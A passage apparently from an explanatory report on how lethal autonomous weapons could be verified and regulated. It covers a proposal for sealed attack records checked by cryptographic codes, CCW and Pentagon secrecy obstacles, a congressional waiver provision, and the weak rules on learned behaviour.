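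In 2013 the arms-control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking individual attacks afterwards. Each weapon system would keep a sealed record of its sensor data and the operator's commands. The army would give an international body only a short code calculated from each record, and the code would reveal nothing about the attack. If an attack later came under suspicion, the army would have to produce the record, and inspectors could recalculate the code to see whether anyone had altered the record.

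The scheme would protect military secrets and make later forgery very difficult. It would not show that the original record was honest, or that an operator who pressed "approve" had examined the target. A drone's computer may not survive the explosion, so the drone would have to send the record to its owners by radio first, which is difficult for a weapon built to work under jamming.

The CCW has no inspectors, and procedural disputes at the November conference prevented its members from reviewing how they were carrying out its existing rules. National secrecy is another obstacle. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has somewhat better access because a provision on notifying it of waivers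 under the directive is now law, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

Learned behaviour is probably the least constrained of the five factors. Rules on hazard and duration can specify a target, a place or a number of minutes, and armies have their own reasons to keep hackers out. Complex weapons face testing requirements that engineers have refined over decades. For learned behaviour, the American directive requires explanations that only insiders see, the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable effects is not law, and states have not agreed on how much unpredictability to allow.
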